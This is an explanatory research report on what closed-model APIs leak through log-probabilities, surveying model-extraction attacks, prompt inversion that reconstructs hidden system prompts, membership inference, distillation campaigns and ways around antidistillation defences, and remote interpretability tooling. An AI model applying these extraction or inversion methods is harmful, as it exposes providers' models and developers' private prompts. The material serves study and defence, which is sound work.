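The two papers discuss several other defences, most of which make the API less useful.

| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks all the methods in both papers | They can't steer the choice of tokens |
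| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Blocks Carlini and colleagues' attack | They can ban tokens but not make them more or less likely |
| Allow logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both at once | Makes it about ten times as expensive | They can't bring a chosen label into the list |
| Remove log-probabilities but keep logit bias | Makes it more expensive | They lose direct measures of confidence and cheap monitoring |
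| Add noise to the logits | Blocks it if there is enough noise | All measurements become less accurate |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Keeps the attacker below the number of logits needed | The provider must track queries across accounts, which threatens privacy |
| Look for suspicious queries | Attackers can often evade detection | Legitimate bulk research may look suspicious |
| Add a non-linear step before the logits | Breaks the linear relation | The model becomes slower and more expensive to run |
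| Add false dimensions to the output matrix | Hides the true width | Almost none |

Ordinary rounding of the weights does not add enough noise to protect a model. When Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of an open Llama model in 8 bits and then 4 bits, they recovered the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

All these methods use logit bias, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. On this evidence, a provider can return 20 log-probabilities per token and still protect its output matrix, as long as customers can't alter the logits. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k sampling settings might also allow extraction, but they don't demonstrate it. Protecting the output matrix is therefore a weak reason to withhold log-probabilities altogether, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra.

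### What 20 values still reveal

Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that a single list of 20 log-probabilities can reveal how precisely the model stores its logits. Each number format can represent only certain values, and subtracting the softmax constant moves the logits off those values. The method searches for a constant that moves all 20 back onto representable values at once.

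Suppose three of the values are −0.374, −1.499 and −2.999. Adding 20.374 to each gives 20, 18.875 and 17.375, which are all multiples of 0.125, the spacing of the bfloat16 format between 16 and 32. Values from a more precise format would be very unlikely to all fit that spacing, particularly with 20 of them.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. This supports the forum participant's suspicion that low-precision arithmetic caused GPT-4.1's coarse log-probabilities. It also means researchers can't recover the missing digits by asking for more decimal places.

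The top 20 also carry information about the input that has little to do with the question. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained probes on a model's logits to predict input details the user hadn't asked about. Probes given only the 20 values a standard API might return were less accurate than those given more logits, but they still did better than chance on many of these details with as few as 100 data points. Predicting details better than chance is far from reading the input, but it could matter if an application's hidden context contained something sensitive and an outsider could repeat the query.

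### Using the output space to audit a provider

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should treat the leak as a feature, because customers could use it to check what they were being served. Two models almost never share a space of possible outputs, so a customer who has mapped that space can distinguish different kinds of update, which cheaper monitoring methods can't do.

| Logits for a fixed prompt | Space of possible outputs | Likely explanation |
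|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed in only a few dimensions | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The researchers had no efficient method for detecting the LoRA case. The audit also costs far more than logprob tracking. They estimated that mapping a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $410 to $2,724, depending on how much the API's answers varied. OpenAI made both the attack and this audit harder when it separated logit bias from log-probabilities.

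Another weakness of the output space as proof of identity is that anyone who maps it can invent false outputs that fit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test based on the rescaling that most models apply just before the output matrix, W. This step gives every hidden vector the same length, so the vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse.

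With two tokens and a hidden dimension of two, suppose the rows of W are (3, 0) and (0, 1) and every hidden vector has length 1. All the model's logits then satisfy

(z₁/3)² + z₂² = 1

The logits (1.8, 0.8) satisfy the first model's condition, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A second model with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has the condition (z₁/2)² + z₂² = 1. The same logits give 1.45, so they could not have come from the second model.

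The researchers tested this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the others' output spaces, so that the older test could not tell them apart. The outputs were still closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's, by several orders of magnitude. The ellipse test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

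Forging an output requires finding the ellipse, and the only known way is to fit it to real outputs. For a hidden dimension d, this takes about d²/2 full outputs, while finding the output space takes about d. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs to fit the ellipse would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The computing time for the fit grows with the sixth power of d. The researchers completed the fit for a model with a hidden dimension of 64, and a rough extrapolation puts the time for a 70-billion-parameter model at thousands of years.

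They propose that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a customer complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse. The customer would need to have saved log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or at least for as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. The text alone, or log-probabilities for only 20 tokens, would prove nothing. A dishonest customer could also splice together real outputs from different conversations. To detect this, the researchers suggest testing whether each output fits the text before it, using something else that log-probabilities reveal.

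### Reconstructing hidden prompts

Many applications place hidden instructions before the user's message. The probabilities of the next token depend on all of this text, including the hidden part. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model, called an inverter, on many known prompts paired with the probabilities they produce. The inverter then guesses an unknown prompt from the probabilities that prompt produces.

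An earlier method recovers hidden prompts from the full list of next-token probabilities at a single position. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on it by using the probabilities at several tokens of the model's answer. Some parts of a prompt affect the probabilities only later in the answer, so more positions reveal more about the prompt. The researchers trained a model to recover prompts from 16 positions, and the share it recovered rose by 5 to 27 percentage points when they gave it 32.

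Using several full lists would normally take too much data, but Nazir and colleagues reduce the amount with the same linear algebra that exposes the hidden dimension. In the toy model, prompt 1 gives log-probabilities of −2.52 for "hot", −1.52 for "salty" and −0.52 for "thin". Subtracting the value for "thin" from the other two leaves −2 and −1, which are the entries of the hidden vector h = (1, 2) in reverse order and with their signs changed. Three log-probabilities are therefore enough to recover h, except for which coordinates it uses.

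One more log-probability than the model has hidden dimensions is normally enough to calculate all the others at the same position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is about 4,600 values per position instead of 100,277. Someone who can collect them effectively has the last layer's activations, in unknown coordinates, and could train a linear probe on them. The earlier layers, which interpretability researchers usually study, stay hidden.

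Nazir and colleagues trained their inverter on 2 million instructions and counted how often it recovered a new prompt exactly. The table compares their inverter with a version of the 2023 method tuned for Llama 2 Chat and with an earlier method that uses only the model's text. The results in the two right-hand columns are for 32 positions.

| Prompts | 2023 method, Llama 2 Chat | Text only, Llama 2 Chat | 2025 method, Llama 2 Chat | 2025 method, Llama 3 Instruct |
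|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 23.4% | 21.1% | 45.4% | 32.6% |
| Coding requests | 8.2% | 16.9% | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set | 6.6% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

With more training positions and 64 positions at test time, the rates for Llama 2 Chat rose to 51.1, 60.5 and 13.0 per cent. This is a large advantage over text, but the rates vary widely with the kind of prompt. They are also lower on the newer model, possibly because its makers trained it more thoroughly to follow instructions safely. The original Llama 2, without chat training, often copied out its own context, and the best of a set of simple requests to repeat the prompt recovered 61.5 per cent of its coding prompts, more than the inverter did.

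Exact recovery is a strict measure, because an inverter that gets one word wrong may still reveal a secret. On the coding requests, the best version for Llama 2 Chat recovered 60.5 per cent of prompts exactly, but its guesses averaged 93 out of 100 for word-level overlap. Nazir and colleagues also report strong results on system messages, the instructions developers are most likely to want to hide.

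Recovering hidden text this way would be much harder with a closed model than with Llama. The attacker needs thousands of log-probabilities at each position, and OpenAI returns only 20. Getting 4,600 values at 32 positions through logit bias alone, at 3.7 queries each, would take about 545,000 queries for one prompt. The attacker would also need an inverter suited to the target model. Collecting 2 million examples this way to train one is unrealistic, though Nazir and colleagues describe a method for adapting an existing inverter to a new model without further training.

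Withholding log-probabilities doesn't keep a prompt secret, however. Morris and colleagues found that, given enough queries, they could estimate enough of the probabilities from text output to reconstruct prompts. *PTP* (2026) uses no probabilities. Its inverter learns to predict each token from the ones after it, so it can start from an answer and work backwards through the prompt. A developer who puts a password or a customer's private details in a system message risks exposing them through any API that returns text.

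### Was a text in the training data?

Membership inference means deciding whether a model's developer trained it on a particular text. Training on a text makes the model predict it better, so the simplest test classifies a text as training data if its average log-probability per token is above some threshold.

A text can be predictable even if the model didn't train on it. A standard legal notice may score −0.5 per token although the model never trained on that copy, while a difficult poem from the training data may score −3. A better test compares the score with that of another model that didn't train on the text. If both models give the notice −0.5, its high score is no evidence that it was in the training data. If the model being tested gives the poem −3.0 and the comparison model gives it −3.6, the first model may have trained on the poem, but it may also just be better at predicting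 poetry.

The signal is usually faint, because a model may see a document only once or twice among trillions of tokens. A test that flags 60 per cent of training texts and 40 per cent of other texts does better than chance, but if a text was equally likely to be in or out of the training data, a flag raises the probability that it was in only from 50 to 60 per cent. Such a test might be good enough to estimate what share of a large collection a company used, but it would be poor evidence in a copyright case about one book.

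Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works, and much of the disagreement is about which texts to compare. A fair test needs members (texts used in training) and non-members from the same source and period, with chance deciding which texts go into training. Outsiders can rarely arrange that for a commercial model. If a test instead uses articles from before the end of training as members and newer ones as non-members, a classifier could separate the two groups by their mentions of new events and people, without access to the model. A high success rate on such a test may therefore have nothing to do with membership.

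Stronger evidence is available when the model has memorised a text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives the model the beginning of a passage and scores the original continuation as a fixed text. If q is the probability that the model would write exactly that continuation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model gives each token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.9, the probability q of generating the whole continuation is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and 580 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once. At 0.3 per token, which is still good prediction, q is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, and no realistic number of attempts would produce it. A long, distinctive passage with a high q therefore almost certainly appeared in the training data, perhaps as a quotation in someone else's text. A low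 q doesn't show that the passage was absent, because models don't memorise most of what they train on.

The result also depends on the sampling settings. If the system samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it cannot reproduce a passage that contains even one token outside that list.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the same idea to books. The researchers get the logits for a whole passage from one run of the model, which takes less computation than generating the text. They can do this because they have the weights and can score any text they like. An author who wants to test one of OpenAI's closed models can't do this and has to try to make the model reproduce the book, which may take hundreds of attempts for each passage.

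## How much do log-probabilities help in copying a model by distillation?

Log-probabilities make distillation more efficient, but it also works with text alone. The companies and agencies that reported large distillation campaigns in 2026 describe copied answers and reasoning but do not mention probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities probably makes copying somewhat more expensive without preventing it.

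Distillation copies a model's behaviour, whereas the extraction attacks on OpenAI's older models recovered numbers from the output matrix. The copier sends prompts to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. The student can be much smaller or have a different architecture. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

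### Two training losses

A loss is a number that measures how far the student is from its target, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. With text alone, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −log s(y)

Here y is the token the teacher wrote, and s(y) is the probability the student gave it. A copier who also has the teacher's probabilities, t, can minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

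KL(t ‖ s) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / sᵢ)

This is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does.

Suppose the teacher is the toy model from the soup example, and an untrained student gives each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25. Under either loss, the negative gradient with respect to a token's logit is the token's target minus the student's current probability. The target is the teacher's probability under the KL loss, while under the text loss it is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for the others.

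| Token | Teacher's probability | Push from full probabilities | Push if the teacher wrote "hot" | Push if the teacher wrote "salty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.644 | +0.394 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| salty | 0.237 | −0.013 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| thin | 0.087 | −0.163 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| loud | 0.032 | −0.218 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

When the teacher outputs "hot", training pushes the student away from "salty" and "loud" equally, although the teacher gives "salty" about seven times the probability of "loud". When the teacher outputs "salty", training pushes the student away from "hot", the teacher's most likely word. These errors cancel out over many samples. For "hot", the average push from text is 0.644 × 0.75 − 0.356 × 0.25, or 0.394, the same as from the full probabilities. But a single sample has a typical error of 0.48, which is larger than the average push, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes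 about 23 samples.

Log-probabilities immediately give the student information that it could otherwise learn from enough of the teacher's text. They help most when several continuations are plausible, and very little when one is almost certain. Text alone can still work if the copier sends each prompt only once, because similar choices recur throughout a large dataset and the errors average out.

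Many methods combine the two losses. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, give the general form as

L = (1 − α) L_text + α L_KL

with α set to 0.5 by default. In their version, the answers come from an existing dataset and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. OpenAI's chat interface can't score supplied text, so a copier would have to use the teacher's own answers.

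### How much better is the student?

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) compared training signals for students with 300 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. One student learned only from the text, one from the full probabilities of a 3-billion-parameter teacher, and others from the probabilities of the teacher's top k tokens. The table shows their average loss per token on similar text, where lower is better.

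| Training signal | Loss | Loss after a simple correction |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.81 | – |
| Top 1 | 3.37 | 2.81 |
| Top 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| Top 20 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Full probabilities | 2.75 | – |

Training on the full probabilities lowered the student model's perplexity from 16.6 to 15.6, about 6 per cent. Training on only the top 20 probabilities, without correcting them, made the student slightly worse than training on text alone.

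Training on the uncorrected lists worked badly because every token outside the top k had a target of zero. With k = 2 in the soup example, the student learns the same probabilities that top-k sampling would use, 0.731 for "hot" and 0.269 for "salty", and zero for "thin" and "loud". It becomes overconfident and learns nothing about rare words. The top-5 student had a calibration error of 7.7 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the student trained on full probabilities.

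The correction in the last column assigns the missing probability to the token that actually came next in the text. With 20 values, the most that OpenAI returns, this recovered 73 per cent of the gain from full probabilities. With one value, which is all that some GPT-5 models returned in users' tests, it recovered none. Another correction, the "ghost token", assigns the missing probability to a single extra token. In the soup example, the targets would be 0.644 and 0.237 for the two returned tokens and 0.119 for everything else. With 50 values, this recovered 59 per cent of the gain.

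More training data reduced the advantage of learning from the teacher's probabilities. When Anshumann and colleagues trained the small student on 100 billion tokens, its loss was 2.48 with or without the teacher. The student trained on the teacher's full probabilities still did slightly better on language tests, averaging 46.2 compared with 45.0 without the teacher. With a larger teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the averages were 57.5 with the teacher's full probabilities and 55.6 without the teacher.

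These experiments are an imperfect guide to copying through an API. The text-only student learned from web pages, while a copier would train on the teacher's answers, which already contain its solutions to problems and its style. The comparison therefore shows how much probabilities add to ordinary text, but not how much they would add to a good collection of the teacher's answers.

The researchers' preferred method avoids the top-k bias by drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position. A student trained on an average of five different tokens per position matched the loss of one trained on the full probabilities. A customer without log-probabilities could imitate this by requesting the next token many times, if the API lets them supply the start of the answer. But 20 draws at every position of a 500-token answer would take 10,000 requests, while a single request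 with log-probabilities would return the 20 most likely tokens at every position.

### When the tokenizers differ

KL divergence compares two lists of probabilities entry by entry, so the teacher and student need the same vocabulary. Companies often use different vocabularies. For example, the teacher may split "precious" into "pre" and "cious" while the student has it as one token.

Suppose the teacher writes "rare", but its list of alternatives shows a probability of 0.20 for "pre". The student can't use this number directly, because it covers "precious" and every other continuation of "pre". To find the probability of "precious", the copier would also need the probability of "cious" after "pre", which the API doesn't report because the teacher wrote "rare" instead.

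A copier can build the student with the teacher's tokenizer, but this rules out most existing models as a starting point unless the copier replaces their vocabulary and retrains them. Alternatively, the copier can compare only the tokens that both vocabularies share, which discards part of the signal.

A student can learn from a teacher's text even if the two models use different tokenizers, because the student's tokenizer can split the text in its own way. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to train a Llama student on answers from a teacher based on Qwen, a different model family. They left out log-probabilities, partly because using them would have required a different training procedure.

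### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
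| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

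Some of the requests used ordinary text to substitute for information the API withholds. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

In the same month, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* attributes the extraction attempts that Google blocked in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world.

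In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using new methods to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide their origin, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in Pakistan's The News.

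The US government repeated the general accusation in a White House memo in April. The Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Anthropic described a much larger campaign in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CyberScoop reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, which would give them realistic prompts as well as answers.

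The same month, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. companies' models on an industrial scale, and claimed that distillation is the "critical core" of their work (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry.

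Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, account data and information from partners. It favours export controls and argues that the campaigns support the case for them. The agencies' account has at least one error in its dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

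None of these accounts reports the use of log-probabilities. The agencies' summary of advanced tactics covers extracted reasoning, automatic switching between access routes and checks for altered answers. But some of the companies could have used log-probabilities. The agencies list GPT-4o among the models that both DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled, and GPT-4o returns up to 20 log-probabilities per token. They also list gpt-oss-20b for Moonshot, and anyone who downloads that model can compute all its logits.

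### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, as Libon and colleagues note. A student model trained on the full reasoning can learn how to break a problem into steps, while one trained only on final answers has to learn this without examples.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained a Qwen student model on 10,000 answers from a larger Qwen model. Removing the working from the answers reduced the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, but its programming score rose from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent, perhaps because a program already contains the steps of its solution.

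The mathematics result probably overstates the effect. Deleting the working from a correct answer shouldn't make the answer wrong, yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. The deletion may have removed or garbled many final answers, and the student would then have trained on the damaged responses. A commercial provider that hid the reasoning but returned a correct answer would harm users much less, and might also hinder copiers less.

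Copiers can respond as DeepSeek did, by asking the model for a written explanation. The explanation may differ from the reasoning the model actually used, but it can still be useful for training if its steps are sound.

### Changing the answers

Jiang also tested defences that alter the text. Even with the most aggressive paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4 per cent in mathematics, slightly more than when trained on unaltered answers. Replacing 30 per cent of answers with deliberately wrong ones lowered the student's mathematics score by about one point, but cut the teacher's score by nearly a quarter. The student was already a capable model, so it may have had little to learn from the teacher, which would make every defence look weak.

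Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had more success in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). They told a language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it would be poor training material, and report a strong effect on students with no loss of accuracy in the teacher's answers. Jiang's paraphraser was told only to reword answers, which may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues could also embed a watermark that students picked up in training, which would help a provider prove that someone had copied its model.

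These tests assumed a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on the response. Libon and colleagues tested a more determined copier against antidistillation sampling, a defence that shifts the teacher's sampling towards tokens expected to harm a student. In the defence's original tests, it reduced students' accuracy by about 40 per cent if the provider accepted a 20 per cent drop in the teacher's accuracy.

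Libon and colleagues tested ways around the defence on 5,231 school mathematics problems. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers restored much of the student's accuracy. Resending the prompts that had produced wrong answers, using twice as many requests as problems, restored almost all of it at the defence's weaker settings. Making every answer start with "First" added about five percentage points more. With enough requests, this almost cancelled the defence at every setting they considered practical. Resending prompts requires the copier to know which answers are right, which is easier in mathematics than in most subjects.

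The last trick requires prefilling, which Anthropic removed starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Prefilling was also among the most useful tools in AuditBench, so removing it to hinder copying makes outside audits harder too.

Fang and colleagues propose defending against distillation by training a matrix that changes the logits before the provider returns them. The matrix is meant to keep the correct token ranked first while removing information that would help a student model. They report that it greatly reduces distillation without lowering accuracy on the task. But the training also rewards raising the correct token's logit, which could make the reported probabilities too high. Researchers would then be measuring the confidence of the altered output, and might not know it.

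The US agencies recommend a similar approach for text, in which the provider subtly changes the answers it gives to suspected distillers. Like distillers, researchers can send many repetitive prompts, so a provider could mistake a benchmark run for distillation. The researcher would then publish results for a model that no ordinary customer uses.

### Accounts, patterns and contracts

Per-account limits work poorly against a campaign spread across many accounts. In the February figures, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole period, which is within the range of an ordinary busy customer. At the peak of the later Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged about 860 exchanges each per day, which is easier to notice.

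Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. These patterns can reveal copying whether or not the API returns log-probabilities. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other companies and has tightened checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, which it says fraudsters exploit most often. A copier can still spread requests among more resellers, and the stricter checks may also delay real researchers.

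Contract terms give a provider grounds to close accounts or sue. According to TechInformed, Google says model extraction violates its terms and may lead to legal action. A contract is much harder to enforce against a foreign company that buys access under false names. Lawfare doubted that the US government's April plan would deter Chinese laboratories.

### What does withholding log-probabilities achieve?

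The 2026 campaigns suggest that text is valuable enough for companies to collect at large scale. They don't show that log-probabilities would have been useless, because copiers use whatever outputs are available. If log-probabilities reduced the number of answers a student model needs, they would lower the copier's bill and the risk of detection.

The savings would probably matter little to a large company. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 output tokens, they would cost about $1.5 million at GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens. Even if log-probabilities halved the number of exchanges, the company would save only about $750,000 and would still need about 75 million exchanges, enough for a provider to notice. A small developer with a few thousand prompts would gain more from the lower cost, provided its student model used the teacher's tokenizer.

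The GPT-6 models seem to offer log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. This limits what a copier can gain from them, because the distillation campaigns often targeted reasoning. A copier could ask the model to write its working in the visible answer and collect log-probabilities for that, but would then be copying the model in its weaker mode.

Withholding log-probabilities hurts researchers more than copiers. A copier can still train a student model on the text the API returns, accepting a somewhat worse student or a larger bill. A researcher estimating the probability of a rare answer has to send the same prompt a huge number of times instead, which could also trigger the provider's systems for detecting distillation.

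## How would an interface for interpretability research on closed models work?

A company could let outsiders study a closed model's activations by running their experiments on its own servers and sending back only the results. The software to do this already exists. A US research service called NDIF uses it to run outside researchers' experiments on large models, but only on models whose weights anyone can download.

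### What researchers asked for

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) observes that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which a developer can let people use without giving them the information. Shevlane suggests two ways to extend this to interpretability. A researcher could write an analysis program and send it to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. Alternatively, the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone reproduce the model.

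Sending the developer a finished program works well if the researcher knows every step in advance, for example to run an existing probe over a set of transcripts. Exploratory work is harder, because each result determines what to look at next. If the developer took a day to check each program, an investigation with 30 steps would take a month.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), the researchers examined what access people in the field actually used. They collected 66 AI safety papers, starting with the publications of five organisations and adding papers that cited them. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers. They sorted the kinds of access into five groups:

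| Kind of access | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Generating text, seeing logits, choosing the sampling method |
| Fine-tuning | Training on examples, with a custom loss or by reinforcement learning |
| Inspecting | Reading weights, activations or gradients |
| Modifying | Changing weights or activations while the model runs |
| Background | Training data, earlier snapshots, related models of other sizes, details of the architecture |

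None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine studied open models, and two combined several kinds of access. The sample favours company research because of where the search started, but the interviews also suggest that interpretability research needs more than an API. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. One said that for interpretability "you'd need everything".

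The interviewees disagreed about whether a developer could support this work and still keep its model's internal values private. One thought researchers could map which parts of a model matter for an answer without seeing those values. Another replied that any such interface would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build "research APIs" that offer logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, families of related models, more information about training, and continued access to old versions. OpenAI has since moved away from two of these recommendations. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

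They left activations and weights off the list because the information was sensitive and the methods for using it were immature. The information is still sensitive, but the second reason is much weaker now. In 2023, an interviewee said no interpretability technique was practical for the largest models. Anthropic has since used activations in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) sets out six requirements for outside scrutiny, called ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources and expertise. Its list of access needs resembles Bucknall and Trager's, with some additions. It calls for reviewers to be able to test the model without its safety training, and to test the other software in the finished product. It also says that reviewers "may need" activations, though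 it describes the methods for using them as still in their infancy. Bucknall and Trager are two of the paper's ten authors, so the agreement between the lists is not independent support for either.

### One experiment, step by step

NNsight, a free Python package, is the most developed technical design. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an answer to Bucknall and Trager's call for a research API, although it mainly provides the access to internals that Bucknall and Trager left out. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service, runs NNsight experiments on shared hardware.

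NNsight turns each experiment into an "intervention graph", a list of operations connected to the model's computation. Connections called getters carry values from the model into the experiment, and setters carry values back into the model.

Suppose a researcher wants to train a deception probe on gpt-oss-20b. The researcher has 1,000 statements, half honest and half dishonest, and needs the output of layer 12 at the last token of each.

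1. The researcher's computer downloads a description of the model, which gives the names and shapes of its parts but not the weights.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that select layer 12's output at the last token and mark it with the command `.save()`.
3. NNsight records these lines as a graph instead of running them. The graph has one getter, which leads from layer 12 to the selection step. NNsight can already check that the result will have 2,880 numbers per statement.
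4. NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF with the statements.
5. NDIF passes the request to a copy of gpt-oss-20b that is already in memory. The model processes the statements as usual, and the server carries out the selection step when the model reaches layer 12.
6. NDIF stores the saved values and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them, about 5.8 megabytes in all.
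7. The researcher trains the probe at home, which produces 2,880 weights and one constant.

The researcher can then include the finished probe in a second graph and apply it to 1,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. The activations for those transcripts would be a 5.8-gigabyte download. If the server instead calculates the probe's score for each token and returns only the scores, the download is 2 megabytes.

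Because NNsight supports training loops, the server could even train the probe and return only the 2,881 numbers that define it. Bucknall and Trager had already noted that a researcher may not need to see the activations a probe learns from.

The researcher needs a setter to find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Their three lines of code set three neurons in one layer to 10, and the model's answer changes from "truth" to "lie".

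A graph can't contain a loop. An experiment can read layer 12 and use the result to change layer 13, but it can't read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20's output depends on layer 5. The researcher would have to save the value from layer 20 in one run and insert it at layer 5 in the next.

### How fast is it?

Large models are slow to load, and one with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, more than most university groups have. NDIF avoids repeated loading by letting many researchers share one copy. Sharing is safe because a graph changes the computation for a single request without changing the stored model.

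Anthropic built an earlier internal system, Garçon, that lets its researchers run arbitrary code on a model held on a remote cluster. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each needs a separate one. With Garçon, at least one frontier laboratory has already built remote access to activations for its own staff. For such a company, much of the remaining work would be making the system safe to open to outsiders.

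Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured speed by running activation patching on batches of 32 examples. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt's run into another's to see which ones affect the answer.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| NNsight and three other packages, all on the researcher's own hardware | About equally fast on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Loading a model on a cluster and using one already loaded on NDIF | Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF's was negligible |
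| Patching on a cluster and through NDIF | NDIF added a roughly constant delay and was faster overall for models with 3 billion or more parameters |
| NDIF and Petals, without changes to activations | About equally fast |
| NDIF and Petals, with patching | NDIF was much faster |

Petals spreads a model across many volunteers' computers. To change an activation, it sends the activations to the researcher's computer, which alters them and sends them back. NDIF makes the change on the server, so it can return only the final measurement. The comparison suggests that an interface should run experiments on the servers that host the model, even when secrecy is not a concern.

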